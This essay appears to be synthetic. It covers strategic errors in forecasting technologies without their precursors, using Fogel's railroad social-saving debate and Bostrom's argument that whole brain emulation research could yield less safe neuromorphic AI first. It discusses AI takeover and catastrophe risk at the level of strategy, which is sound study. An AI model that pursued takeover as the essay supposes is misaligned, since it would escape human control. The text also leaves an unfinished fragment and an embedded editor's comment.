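# Strategic errors from imagining a technology arriving without its precursors

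## What the mistake is and why it is easy to make

People often argue about technology strategy by supposing that one future technology exists and working out what would follow. Some farmed animal advocates, for example, ask what AI will do for cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells without slaughter. They expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly all human cognitive work, to solve the remaining technical problems, but they expect today's political obstacles to remain. *AI does not absolve us of helping animals*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls these obstacles "people problems" and asks who will convince the food regulators and whether anyone can persuade Florida or Montana to permit sales.

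*The future will be weirder than that*, an early 2026 essay on the same forum, objects that forecasts of this kind change one thing and hold everything else fixed. A machine that can do a cell biologist's work can also do a lobbyist's or a regulator's, so the politics of 2026 are a poor guide to a world with such machines. The essay also finds it implausible that factory farming could survive transformative AI, but that does not follow, since the meat industry would have the machines too. The essay is right, though, that a forecast that assumes AGI needs to give a reason for assuming that today's approval process will remain.

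Judging a technology in isolation means estimating its effect by adding it to today's world and holding everything else fixed. Technologies arrive after the steps that made them possible and alongside others with the same causes, and people have usually had some time to react. An estimate that leaves these out can still be right if they happen not to matter much, but it can also get the sign of the effect wrong, leading people to push for a harmful technology or oppose a helpful one.

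### Having a technology and pushing for it

"What if we had X today?" and "What changes if we push for X?" are easy to confuse because both are counterfactual questions, about what would happen if some fact were different. The first supposes that X already exists, while the second supposes that somebody acts differently this year and considers everything that would change as a result. A funder or a government can act only on the answer to the second, because they can't make a finished invention exist today.

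Write V for how good an outcome is, and E for an average over the ways things might go, weighted by their probability. Then:

Value of having X today = V(today's world with X) − V(today's world)

Value of pushing for X = E[V(future) if we push] − E[V(future) if we do not]

The second line compares two expected futures and leaves out today's world. X may well exist in both futures, since somebody else may build it anyway, and in that case the push only makes X arrive sooner. Other technologies also arrive in both futures, and the push may change when they do.

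Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that a vaccine system able to protect against engineered viruses is due in 2040, and that the ability to engineer such viruses will become common in 2045. A research program brings the vaccines forward to 2035. Judged in isolation, the program yields five extra years of protection. Now suppose that the same laboratory methods serve both purposes, so that the program also brings the viruses forward, to 2037. Without the program the world has a head start of five years. With it, the head start is two. If the length of the head start is what counts, the program has done harm, even though the vaccines work exactly as promised. (If natural outbreaks in the late 2030s are the larger worry, it has done good.)

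In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the same reasoning to its limit. An intervention that sped up everything equally would make every outcome arrive sooner without changing any of them. The effect of an intervention therefore depends on what it speeds up relative to other things, which an estimate based on X alone leaves out.

### What the estimate leaves out

A technology usually needs precursors, which are technologies, skills or institutions that must exist before it. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg notes that a telescope requires clear glass and a telegraph requires electricity. People can sometimes see such a requirement long in advance. Emanuel Swedenborg observed in 1714 that a heavier-than-air flying machine would need a motor with enough force for its weight. Anyone who imagined airplanes over the Europe of 1714, with nothing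 else changed, was therefore imagining something impossible. A motor light enough to lift an airplane is also light enough to drive a carriage, so motors had begun to change the world before airplanes arrived. Cars had been on sale for more than a decade when the Wright brothers flew in 1903.

Other technologies may share X's causes without being steps toward it. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that uranium nuclei can split, a discovery that made both nuclear power stations and nuclear bombs possible. Someone who imagined adding cheap atomic electricity to the world of 1938 would have had a fair idea of the reactor but no idea of the world in which engineers would build it. The bomb came in 1945, nine years before a nuclear power station first supplied a grid.

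Some developments follow a new technology almost at once, because the technology makes them easy and somebody wants them. Sandberg notes that the airplane implies the potential for bombing. In 1911, eight years after the first airplane flight, an Italian pilot dropped small bombs by hand on enemy camps in Libya. Even an accurate estimate of what airplanes would do for travel and the mail would have missed much of their effect on the twentieth century.

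Finally, the mistake leaves out how people respond to a technology they see coming. In the early 1990s armies were close to having lasers that could permanently blind soldiers. In 1995 states adopted a protocol banning such weapons, and the International Committee of the Red Cross praised it for coming before any use on the battlefield. Sandberg reports broad support for the protocol and little interest in the weapons since, although the lasers that armies have developed to dazzle people or disable sensors may partly get around it. A forecast that put blinding lasers into the wars of 1990 would have left out this treaty, which states adopted because they saw the weapons coming.

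Forecasters leave out even ordinary, familiar reactions. In *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, Lukas Gloor (2024) describes making this mistake during the Covid pandemic. People who wanted to stay out of hospital changed their behavior whether or not the law required it. Gloor had not allowed for this and so predicted too large a difference between countries with and without lockdowns. Gloor notes that the correction does not by itself count against lockdowns. If people stay home anyway, a lockdown saves fewer lives, but it also burdens them less.

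Society's reaction to the early stages of a technology can reverse a conclusion about strategy. Bostrom reconstructs an example from Eric Drexler, an early theorist of molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of building things atom by atom. The argument is that the risks are great and reducing them will take long preparation. Society will prepare only once it takes the prospect seriously, which will happen only once a large research effort is under way. An effort that starts early, with primitive tools, will take longer to succeed and so leave more years for preparation. Research on the dangerous technology should therefore begin immediately. Bostrom presents the argument without endorsing it. Its weak point is the assumption that alarm leads to preparation, when it might as easily lead to a race to develop the technology.

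### Differential technological development and technology coupling

The idea that strategy should attend to the order of inventions is old. Sandberg traces a version of it to the Mohists of ancient China, who spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make attacking cities impractical. Bostrom gave the idea its modern name, differential technological development, in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that if a feasible technology has large commercial potential, probably nobody can prevent its development, because there are too many independent powers and too little surveillance for a fully effective ban, but that people can still influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. Differential technological development means trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biotechnology, that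 would mean developing vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors well before biological weapons.

*Superintelligence* defends the principle against the objection that steering research is futile because someone will eventually build everything anyway. Bostrom remarks that scientists raise this objection to cuts in their funding but almost never to increases, though it ought to apply equally to both. Even if every important capability does arrive eventually, it still matters when it arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances.

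Chapter 14 of the book adds a complication that Bostrom calls technology coupling, a term credited to Carl Shulman. Two technologies are coupled when their timing is linked in a predictable way, so that developing one has "a robust tendency to lead to the development of the other". The other may be a necessary precursor, or an application or next step too obvious and attractive to pass up. The main argument against judging a technology in isolation is that there is no point in hastening a desirable technology if it requires first developing an extremely undesirable one, or if it would immediately produce something extremely undesirable. Bostrom's main example is whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed computer model of a particular brain. The worry is that research towards it might produce a less safe kind of AI first.

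Coupling requires a predictable and robust link, and many effects are looser than that. A push toward emulating brains would advance neuroscience in general, and Bostrom mentions lie detection and new medical treatments among the possible results. Spillovers are effects like these, on things other than a technology's intended use. They are harder to foresee than couplings, but together they can matter even if each one is unlikely.

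Bostrom first treated the risk of creating superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, as fixed, and later dropped that assumption. His 2002 paper recommends getting superintelligence early because it would help humanity manage nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to reduce the dangers of superintelligence. His 2014 book repeats this case for the order of arrival, but points out that arguments for "sooner" assume that creating superintelligence is equally risky whenever people do it. Bostrom gives reasons to expect the risk to fall over several decades, mainly that researchers would have longer to work out how to control such a system. The argument for haste is much weaker if the risk depends on the date.

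The 2002 paper also treats commercial pull as given, which Michael Nielsen (2024) disputes in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*. Opponents of nuclear power never stopped it altogether, but Nielsen finds it plausible that they stopped or long delayed certain kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop. A defender of Bostrom could reply that those technologies then lacked large commercial potential and were never exceptions. Nielsen anticipates this reply and answers that commercial potential is "far from intrinsic to the technology", because public sentiment, among other things, can change it radically. This seems right, whether sentiment raises that potential or lowers it. Arguments that a technology is bound to come because it will be profitable have often assumed that voters, insurers and regulators will keep treating it as they do now.

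Nielsen also doubts that anyone can reliably sort technologies into protective and dangerous ones. Many analysts feared that Ronald Reagan's proposed shield against long-range missiles would make war more likely, though it looks purely defensive if one imagines adding it to the world and changing nothing else. A country safe from retaliation can strike first with less risk, and the Soviet Union, knowing this, might have acted rashly before the shield was ready. Nielsen recommends that people regularly re-evaluate, using independent sources, whether a given line of work is protective, but does not conclude that the category is useless.

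### Why people make the mistake

A world with one new technology is easier to picture than a world with many changes, because everybody already knows today's institutions, prices and habits. A scenario with twenty interacting novelties requires twenty guesses, any of which a critic can attack. In *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), the research group Forethought says it suspects that scenarios in which AGI arrives in a world much like the present one get too much attention because they are easier to imagine. But assuming that today's arrangements will stay in place is also a guess, even if it feels more modest.

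The mistake is also easy to make because holding other things equal is a sound method for small changes. An economist who asks what happens when one bakery doubles its output can assume the price of wheat stays the same, because one bakery buys too little wheat to affect it. If every bakery in the country doubled its output, the same assumption would give a wrong answer.

In technology, this method is safe only if the effect on everything else is small compared with the effect on X. This is easy to overlook because any one grant or program is tiny. But a grant that brings both X and a dangerous relative of X forward by a week has side effects just as large, in proportion, as a national program that brings both forward by ten years.

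In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, Jan Kulveit (2026) makes a related criticism of economists who write about the world after AGI. Kulveit argues that they let some parameters change but assume that the structure of the economy and society stays the same. Kulveit concedes that this assumption mostly worked for earlier technologies, when enthusiasts predicted that free access to knowledge or instant worldwide communication would transform society and people who expected continuity were more accurate. That record deserves some weight, but it comes from technologies that left humans doing nearly all of the thinking, which AGI by definition would not.

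Researchers can still isolate a technology on purpose. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes that some of them pick one specific technology, such as probes that copy themselves from star to star, state their assumptions about the capability and running costs of AI workers, and estimate how long those workers would need to develop it. Such an exercise openly holds a great deal fixed. The mistake would be to treat the estimate as a forecast of the whole world or as a reason to start funding probes.

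Judging a technology in isolation does not consistently lead to optimism or to pessimism. Someone who imagined atomic electricity in 1938 but missed the bomb would have been too hopeful, while someone who imagined blinding lasers in 1990 but missed the protocol banning them would have been too alarmed. Discounting every hopeful scenario, or every frightening one, by a standard amount therefore would not fix the mistake. The fix requires asking what in particular would come before the technology, alongside it and after it.

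Sometimes no helpful precursor arrives first. Sandberg observes that some inventions are "sleeping beauties", possible for a long time before anyone puts in the effort, and that there is no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. Chinese sources document inoculation against smallpox in 1549, and the practice may be several centuries older. European ships reached the Americas without it, and epidemics killed a large part of the population there. It would have been a mistake to assume that a civilization able to cross oceans would already know how to protect people from the diseases it carried.

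## A historical test: American growth without railroads

Nobody can yet check a forecast about a future technology, but historians can estimate what a past economy would have lost without a technology it had. They hold other things fixed and calculate the loss from records of what people shipped, paid and produced. The best-known attempt concerns the railroads of the nineteenth-century United States. Economists have redone the calculation several times since 1964, and their estimates of the loss range from under 3 percent of national output to more than 25 percent, mostly because they held different things fixed.

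### Fogel's social saving

In the early 1960s many scholars thought that railroads had been indispensable to American growth. The economist Walt Rostow argued that economies "take off" into self-sustaining growth driven by a leading sector, such as railroads. As the economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016) points out, people who could influence development policy listened to Rostow, so the claim had practical consequences. Everyone agreed that railroads had mattered, so a critic had to show how much.

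Robert Fogel tried to do so in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964). He took the farm goods that Americans shipped in 1890 and asked how much more it would have cost to move the same goods between the same places by water and wagon. He called the difference the social saving of the railroads:

Social saving = (cost per ton by water and wagon − cost per ton by rail) × tons that the railroads carried

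On the long hauls from the Midwest to the East and South, railroads saved surprisingly little, about 0.6 percent of gross national product (GNP). Freight rates per ton were lower by boat than by train. Railroads cost less overall only after Fogel added costs not included in those rates, such as cargo lost on the way and the larger stocks merchants would have needed because boats are slow and northern canals freeze in winter.

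The short hauls from farms to local markets mattered more, because wagons were expensive. Fogel assumed that farmers would have abandoned land more than about forty miles from navigable water, so he counted the lost value of that land instead of an unrealistically high wagon cost. With these hauls included, railroads' saving on farm goods was about 2.7 percent of GNP. Fogel then supposed that Americans without railroads would have dug some 5,000 miles of extra canals and improved their country roads, which lowered the estimate to about 1.8 percent. He put the saving on all freight at no more than 5 percent, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *railroad redux*.

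Fogel knew that a country without railroads would not have shipped the same goods between the same places. He kept the shipments fixed because he thought this could only exaggerate the loss. Suppose a railroad carries 100 tons at $1 a ton and a boat would charge $3. With shipments fixed, the social saving is $200. At the boat's price, though, shippers might send only 60 tons, paying $120 extra. Moving the other 40 tons must have been worth less than $3 a ton to them, so giving up those shipments costs them less than $2 a ton, or less than $80 in total. The true loss is therefore below $200. On this reasoning, the false assumption made Fogel's conclusion safer, since even an exaggerated loss was small.

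Chicago Booth's *What If Railroads Didn’t Change the World?* recommends Fogel's work to business students as a lesson in how easily people overstate the benefits of a new technology when they compare it with nothing, rather than with the next best way of doing the same job. Later research has not overturned that lesson, though it has overturned Fogel's upper limit on the benefits of railroads.

### What the later estimates added

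A new railroad line changes more than the price of existing shipments. It can raise farm values in counties it never enters, if their goods travel over it later in the trip, and it can hurt river towns that used to have local customers to themselves. Comparing counties with and without track will miss these effects.

Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, an article that shares its main title with Fogel's book, dealt with this by measuring each county's market access. In its simplest form:

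Market access of a county = sum over all destination counties of (population × shipping cost^−θ)

Here θ measures how sharply trade falls as shipping costs rise. A county has good market access if it can reach many people cheaply, no matter which counties the track crosses. Donaldson and Hornbeck mapped the railroads and waterways, worked out the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties, and estimated how farmland values rose with market access between 1870 and 1890. They concluded that removing all the railroads in 1890 would have cut the total value of American farmland by 60 percent, and that extra canals and better roads would have made up for little of the loss.

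The 60 percent loss is a share of the value of farmland, so it cannot be compared directly with Fogel's 2.7 percent of GNP. As a yearly loss to the whole economy, it equals 3.2 percent of GNP. Counting the effects of track on distant counties therefore raised Fogel's estimate by half a percentage point.

In *Growth Off the Rails*, Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) moved the estimate much further by dropping an earlier assumption. Fogel, like Donaldson and Hornbeck, assumed that businesses expand until the last dollar they spend on labor, materials and equipment brings in exactly one dollar of output. If so, a factory that makes slightly less because freight is expensive saves as much in costs as it loses in revenue. But in the manufacturing censuses, manufacturers across American counties spent on average only about 80 cents for each dollar of revenue. Hornbeck and Rotemberg interpret the gap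 as a sign that factories were too small, perhaps because they had the power to keep prices high or could not borrow enough to grow. If so, anything that led factories to expand would add more to the value of output than the expansion cost.

Railroads led manufacturers to expand. Between 1860 and 1880, counties whose market access grew more also saw more growth in manufacturing and in its surplus of revenue over costs, which Hornbeck and Rotemberg call aggregate productivity. The surplus grew because manufacturing expanded in places where more of it was worthwhile, and not because factories became noticeably more efficient.

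To get from counties to the nation, Hornbeck and Rotemberg used a model of trade between counties, and here they had to decide what would have happened to the population. Millions of people immigrated during the railroad age, and many might not have come to a poorer country. The model gives these losses for 1890:

| US population without railroads | Loss of national productivity | Fall in workers' real wages |
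|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.5% | 32.7% |
| 33% smaller | 14% | 22% |
| 51% smaller | 20% | 13% |
| 66% smaller | 26.7% | None |

These losses are in addition to the extra transport costs that Fogel measured. Even with an unchanged population, the total is 8.2 percent, about three times his figure.

The bottom row, which Hornbeck and Rotemberg treat as their main estimate, describes a United States with a third of its actual population, in which those who remain earn the same real wages as before. Much of the 26.7 percent reflects the economy's smaller size. In the top row, national productivity falls little by comparison, but workers lose about a third of their real wages because they crowd into the places that boats can reach. Someone concerned with American industrial power would rank these rows in the opposite order from someone concerned with the average worker's welfare.

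The result also depends heavily on the gap between revenue and cost. Hornbeck and Rotemberg assume that farming and other sectors had gaps like those in manufacturing. If only manufacturing had them, the 26.7 percent falls to 16.5, and with no gaps anywhere this kind of loss disappears. The true figure could also be higher than any in the table, because the model holds the country's technical knowledge fixed and so leaves out any inventions that larger markets encouraged, as well as the management methods that railroad companies pioneered.

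If Hornbeck and Rotemberg are even roughly right, Fogel's estimate was not the upper limit he took it to be. Suppose the 40 tons that nobody ships at the boat's price are flour, and that the mill spent 80 cents to make each dollar's worth. When the mill cuts its output, the country also loses the other 20 cents, and Fogel's formula omits that loss. The loss grows as shippers respond more to the higher price, which is the reverse of what Fogel supposed. By holding shipments fixed, which seemed to make his estimate cautious, he left out what may be the largest effect.

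In this model, replacing the railroads with Fogel's proposed canals still leaves a loss of 23.5 percent, so the canals offset only 12 percent of the loss from removing the railroads. In Fogel's calculation, canals and better roads together offset a third.

### Which facts may stay fixed

Population, freight rates and factory size are all facts about 1890, and each estimate holds some of them fixed while letting others change. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1940s how hard it is to give a general rule for choosing which facts to hold fixed.

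Goodman's example was a dry match that nobody struck. "If someone had struck it, it would have lit" seems true, given that the match was dry and there was oxygen in the room. But the match did not light, and if we keep that fact and drop the dryness, we can argue just as well that if someone had struck the match, it would have been wet. Obviously we should keep the dryness. Goodman called a fact cotenable with a supposition if the fact would still have held if the supposition had been true. But this definition is itself a counterfactual, so we must already know some counterfactuals before we can judge any.

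Fogel based his water rates on what boats charged in 1890, with some corrections, but shipowners set those rates while competing with railroads for customers. The Minneapolis Fed reports the economist Thomas Holmes's criticism that Fogel assumed water transport would have stayed competitive without railroads. If shipowners would have used their new market power to raise prices, then the 1890 rates are not cotenable with the absence of railroads, because the rates would have been different without them.

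One way out of Goodman's circle is to build an explicit theory from other sources and use it to decide which facts would change. *Intersecting Processes* traces this approach to the philosopher Jon Elster. Economists use it routinely. Fogel, for instance, could use a theory of how prices respond to competition to decide how to treat the shipowners. But in *Logic and Society* (1978), Elster argued that this remedy can undermine the counterfactual it was meant to support.

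### Elster's objection

Fogel suggested that in a country without railroads, motor vehicles might have come sooner. This takes into account how people would have responded, which judging a technology in isolation leaves out. But it depends on a theory of invention in which strong demand for land transport tends to produce a machine that meets it. Americans of the 1820s already had that demand, and engineers already had steam engines and iron rails. A theory strong enough to predict earlier trucks would therefore presumably also predict railroads, which would rule out the world Fogel was describing. A weaker theory would allow a world without railroads, but it might be too weak to support any conclusion about trucks.

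This objection is good, but it is strongest against theories that make inventions inevitable. In *King Kong and Cold Fusion*, an essay on counterfactuals in the history of technology, Mokyr (2001) argues against such theories. Their defenders point to the many inventions that several people made independently. Mokyr replies that this shows only that an invention is likely once the background knowledge exists, and that the knowledge itself need not have appeared. Even with that knowledge, somebody has to turn it into a working technique, and people then have to choose that technique over others. Chance and local preference affect every stage. If he is right, a theory of invention can deal in probabilities, and it can imply that early trucks are more likely in a world without railroads while leaving such a world possible.

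That answers Elster's charge of contradiction, but it leaves the harder task of explaining why there were no railroads. If nobody had learned to build a good steam engine, there would have been no steamboats either, and Fogel's alternative transport system depended on them. Another possibility is that people knew how to build railroads but states banned them from carrying freight. New York did this when it chartered the Utica and Schenectady Railroad in 1833, to protect the state's Erie Canal. If every state had imposed such a ban and kept it, legislators would have had the same motive to ban freight trucks, and motor vehicles might well have come later. Whatever removes the railroads has other effects too, so whether Fogel's suggestion about trucks is right could depend on the cause.

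Fogel's book depended little on this suggestion, however. Earlier trucks would have made it easier to do without railroads, so leaving them out does not make his estimate smaller. The social saving is based on freight rates and price theory. Mokyr observes that much of economic history has used price theory to link supposition to result, while the theory of useful knowledge is far less developed. Elster's objection is serious for claims about what people would have invented, but it barely affects a claim about what wagons would have cost.

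The economic historian Stanley Engerman, a longtime collaborator of Fogel's, replied to Elster in *III. Counterfactuals and the new economic history* (1980). Engerman saw little disagreement in principle, and thought that focusing on broad philosophical questions might obscure what much of the controversy was really about. Later research partly supports him, since the largest revision to Fogel's answer came from old census returns on what manufacturers spent and earned. But the census cannot show how many immigrants would have stayed in Europe without railroads, and changing that assumption alone moves Hornbeck and Rotemberg's estimate from 5.5 percent to 26.7 percent.

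Fogel's best defense is that he was measuring how much the economy of 1890 depended on railroads, not describing a possible history. His opponents said that railroads were indispensable, which is already a claim about what would happen without them. An engineer can likewise calculate how much weight a column bears by working out what the building would do without it, and does not need to explain how the builders came to leave it out.

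This seems to me~

<!-- Editor: delete the unfinished sentence directly above ("This seems to me~"). -->

The defense works for the narrow question of what it would have cost to move the goods of 1890. It works less well against Rostow, who was talking about growth and dated the American take-off to the 1840s and 1850s. A country that had never had railroads would have reached 1890 with different towns, farms and canals. *Reassessing Railroads and Growth* (Swisher, 2017) comes closer to the question of growth by starting in 1830, removing the ability to build railroads, and letting the canal network develop in response. The defense also doesn't answer Hornbeck and Rotemberg's criticism of Fogel's ceiling, which applies even to a pure measure of dependence.

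### When there is no record

Fogel and his successors knew what railroads were, what they charged and what the alternatives cost. A forecaster knows none of this about a technology that does not exist yet, and will have no census data to correct the estimate before people have to act on it. The range of estimates for a future technology should therefore usually be wider than the one for railroads, which is already very wide.

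The railroad estimates also suggest that redoing a rough forecast with different things held fixed is probably more useful than refining a single version. Donaldson and Hornbeck's much better treatment of geography changed the answer by half a percentage point, while changing an assumption about factories or migration changed it several-fold. Forecasters should also distrust the claim that a simplification is conservative. Fogel argued carefully that his was, but the argument failed because of a feature of the economy unrelated to transport.

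Elster's problem is milder for future technologies, because nobody has to explain away a historical fact and a decision to fund a line of research can really happen. But anyone who wants to change the order in which technologies arrive still needs a theory of invention. If the theory says each technology follows the last on a fixed schedule, nobody can change the order. A theory loose enough to allow changes means that a technology coupling can only be a tendency. Evidence that two particular technologies share methods, equipment or researchers will support a coupling better than any general view of how invention works.

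Decision-makers also rarely choose between a technology and its complete absence. When Hornbeck and Rotemberg ran their model with the railroad network frozen as it stood in 1880, productivity in 1890 came out 2.6 percent lower, about a tenth of the loss from having no railroads at all. A legislator voting on railroad subsidies in 1880 would have needed an estimate like the 2.6 percent, adjusted for the track that companies would have laid without subsidies.

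## Whole brain emulation and the AI it might produce on the way

Bostrom's main example of technology coupling is whole brain emulation, which would require copying one person's brain in enough detail that the copy behaves as that person would. Some people who worry about advanced AI have hoped that emulation would arrive first.

### The case for putting emulation first

An AI built from scratch might pursue almost any goal, and nobody has a reliable way of giving it goals that people would endorse. An emulation of a decent person would presumably keep that person's goals. People also have long experience of what human minds can and can't do. And because brains are messy and hard to improve, an emulation might take longer than an AI to become overwhelmingly powerful, leaving more time to correct mistakes. If some kind of machine intelligence is coming anyway, these points suggest that emulated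 people should come first.

Eth (2017) adds several reasons in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*. Brains tolerate small disturbances, so minor copying errors might do little harm. Psychologists and psychiatrists could screen emulations for antisocial tendencies. A single dangerous emulation would begin with roughly the abilities of one human, and none of the billions of humans alive has taken over the world. Emulations of careful, ethical people, running much faster than biological brains, could then work out how to build AI safely. Eth thinks that if such a team couldn't do it, ordinary humans would be even less likely to.

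Much of this may be right, but it assumes the emulation already exists. Researchers would first have to develop it, and other people could use what they learned along the way.

### Three steps, and what each would give AI developers

In a 2014 article for The Conversation, Bostrom describes how emulation might work. Technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices and scan the slices with an array of microscopes. Image recognition software would then trace the connections between neurons in the scans. Researchers would combine this map with models of how each type of neuron behaves, and a powerful computer would simulate the whole structure. Bostrom thinks this would take very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough, since the builders could copy much that they didn't understand.

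Scans alone would give AI developers very little. A wiring map made from them might show whether the cortex repeats a standard unit and how those units connect, but it wouldn't show how the connections change when a person learns.

Accurate models of neurons and circuits would be more useful. If researchers found the rule by which neurons adjust their connections, a developer could use it in a system that didn't resemble any person's brain. Progress in simulation would mean faster chips and better software for large networks. Because AI companies already have strong reasons to develop these, Bostrom expects extra money for computer hardware to make little difference.

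AI developers also have a lower standard to meet than people building emulations. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces the internal causes of behavior. It contrasts this with a language model trained on a person's diary, which might imitate that person's style well but would probably invent an answer about a childhood memory the diary never mentions. That would be a failure for someone building an emulation, but an AI developer can still sell the system if it is useful enough.

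### Why Bostrom expects something worse to come first

Neuromorphic AI borrows mechanisms from the brain without copying any particular brain. Bostrom expects that work on emulation would probably lead to neuromorphic AI before it produced even a crude, distorted copy of a human mind.

He considers neuromorphic AI especially unsafe because developers who copy parts of the brain may not understand why the result works. Emulation has this weakness too, but a good emulation would at least have human motives, which neuromorphic AI would not have by default. So pushing for emulation as the safest option could produce neuromorphic AI, the least safe one, when not intervening might have led to an AI that its designers understood reasonably well.

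Eth accepts this ranking and draws it as a J-shaped curve. As a design becomes more like a brain, its expected safety first falls because the design gets messier, and rises again only when the design is close enough to a human brain to inherit human values.

A more recent essay, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, applies similar reasoning to research progress. It argues that solving between 5 and 95 percent of the problems would be quite bad, and that most projects that make real progress will end up in that range. It also points out that researchers who lack data on part of the brain will be tempted to fill the gap with machine learning, training the missing part until the whole model performs well. Finding an algorithm that works is easier than finding the one humans use, so each patch is likely to make the system more capable without making it more human. This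 is the essay's best point, because it shows how a project could drift toward neuromorphic AI without anyone deciding to build it.

### What a finished emulation would offer

Bostrom also doubts the claimed advantages of emulations themselves. People would plausibly understand an emulation's abilities better than an AI's. But they have experience only with ordinary human minds, and they have no idea how such a mind would respond to changes meant to make it smarter. A carefully designed AI might be more predictable in that respect.

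Emulations might not inherit human values either. Reproducing a person's motives could require a more exact copy than reproducing their ability to do useful work. If so, the first commercially useful emulations might have a person's skills but lack their conscience. Even a perfect copy could be selfish or cruel, as humans can be. Nobody knows how a kind person would behave after becoming superhumanly intelligent and getting a chance to take over the world.

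The remaining claim is that emulation would lead to a slower takeoff, the period in which machine intelligence goes from having modest effects on the world to overwhelming ones. Bostrom finds it unclear why emulation would have this effect. One possible reason is that emulations would probably use computing power less efficiently than AI, so they might have less spare hardware to expand into. A slower takeoff would also make it more likely that several powers end up competing, which he doubts is desirable. *Superintelligence 27*, a 2015 post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, suggests that an emulation takeoff could even be faster, because there is an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress.

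### The second transition

Emulations would not remove the need to deal with AI. Bostrom expects mature AI to be more powerful than any emulation, so a world that got emulations first would still face a later transition to AI. Write p₁ for the risk of catastrophe in the transition to emulation, and p₂ for the risk in the later transition to AI if the world survives the first. Then:

Total risk = p₁ + (1 − p₁) × p₂

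Suppose, for illustration, that going straight to AI carries a 30 percent risk and that the transition to emulation carries a 10 percent risk. If emulations did nothing to make AI safer, the total risk of developing emulation first would be 37 percent. Emulations would have to cut the AI risk from 30 to about 22 percent to break even, and to about 11 percent to bring the total down to 20 percent.

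Bostrom imagines a project that is six months ahead of its rivals and runs cooperative, patient emulations at 100,000 times human speed. The emulations would have 50,000 years of subjective time to work on AI safety before facing competition from other emulations. This scenario assumes a lot of fast hardware and a leader who spends the six months on safety.

The economist Robin Hanson describes a more competitive world in *The Age of Em* (2016), where markets select emulations for profitable work. Eth finds this somewhat reassuring because Hanson expects most emulations to be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people today. But Eth concedes that such a competitive economy might also push firms to neglect safeguards when they build AI.

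Bostrom concludes that the step to AI would probably be safer after emulation, but that the total risk is very unclear. He thinks putting emulation first is attractive only to someone quite pessimistic about biological humans managing the step to AI themselves. Eth is more favorable to this order, mainly because Eth thinks p₁ is small and emulations would reduce p₂ a lot.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 30 percent by default, 20 percent if emulation comes first (counting both transitions), and 45 percent if neuromorphic AI comes first. Someone who compared only the first two would support a push for emulation.

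Now suppose that a large research program has a 0.2 chance of making emulation come first, a 0.3 chance of making neuromorphic AI come first, and a 0.5 chance of changing nothing. Then:

Risk with the program = (0.2 × 20%) + (0.3 × 45%) + (0.5 × 30%) = 32.5%

The program raises the risk by 2.5 percentage points, even though emulation itself is 10 points safer than the default. To find the break-even point, write e for the chance that the program makes emulation come first and n for the chance that it makes neuromorphic AI come first:

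Change in risk, in percentage points = 15n − 10e

The program helps only if e is more than 1.5 times n. Here it is only two-thirds of n. The chance that nothing changes affects the size of the result but not its sign. For any other set of risks, as long as emulation is safer than the default and neuromorphic AI is more dangerous, the program helps if:

e / n > (neuromorphic risk − default risk) / (default risk − emulation risk)

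The required ratio is sensitive to the inputs. If the second transition were more dangerous and raised the emulation-first total to 28 percent, the program would have to be 7.5 times as likely to produce emulation as neuromorphic AI. If the neuromorphic risk were 35 percent instead of 45, a ratio of 0.5 would be enough, and the program described above would lower the total risk to 29.5 percent.

Eth supports speeding up emulation only if this does not raise the chance of getting neuromorphic AI first. This means n must be zero or less, which is stricter than the example requires. But the example leaves out Bostrom's point that the risk may fall with time. If emulation was going to come first anyway, speeding it up would only leave less time to prepare.

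### How much partial understanding is worth

The coupling is weak if half-finished emulation research is of little use to anyone. Hanson compares emulation to porting software. A programmer can run an old program on a new machine by writing code that lets the new machine follow the old machine's instructions, without needing to understand the program itself. This suggests that partial progress may yield little, since a half-finished emulator for an old games console doesn't run half the games, and writing it doesn't teach anyone how to design a game. If human intelligence depends on many evolved parts that only work together, knowing some of the parts may not help AI developers much.

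In *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, Katja Grace (2014) thinks technology usually improves smoothly, but that emulation might be an exception because it would amount to stealing a technology from nature. Similarly, if an advanced civilization kept its nanotechnology locked up nearby, better lock-picking tools would give us none of it until one day they gave us a lot.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in the same discussion that there is a continuum between learning useful principles from the brain and copying it in detail. Researchers could reproduce some features of human thinking, or extract principles for other AI systems, well before an emulation was cheap enough to replace human workers. He agreed that emulation would probably bring a big jump in capabilities if it happened, but he thought it was somewhat unlikely to happen because AI would probably advance rapidly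 first as people got better at learning from the brain. The exception would be if neuroscience stayed very bad while imaging and computing became good enough to copy a brain anyway.

Grace answered that much of the continuum would still involve copying, and expected a jump there too. The history of AI gives Christiano some support. Artificial neural networks use simple units with adjustable connections, an idea taken from the brain, and leave out almost everything else about it, so at least one important part could be separated from the rest. That doesn't show that other equally valuable parts remain to be found.

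If Hanson's comparison is right, it weakens both Bostrom's objection and one of the arguments for emulation. Emulations that appeared abruptly would give society less experience with weaker versions. People would still see scanning facilities being built, which is why Bostrom expects emulation to give more warning than AI, but they would have to prepare for something that had not yet worked at all.

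### Which research to push

Funders can favor some parts of emulation research over others. In a note to his book, Bostrom suggests that it is probably better to promote scanning than models of how neurons compute. Scanning research reveals less that AI developers could use. Better scanning would also make it easier to copy many different people, and it might leave computing power as the last obstacle, which would tend to slow the takeoff.

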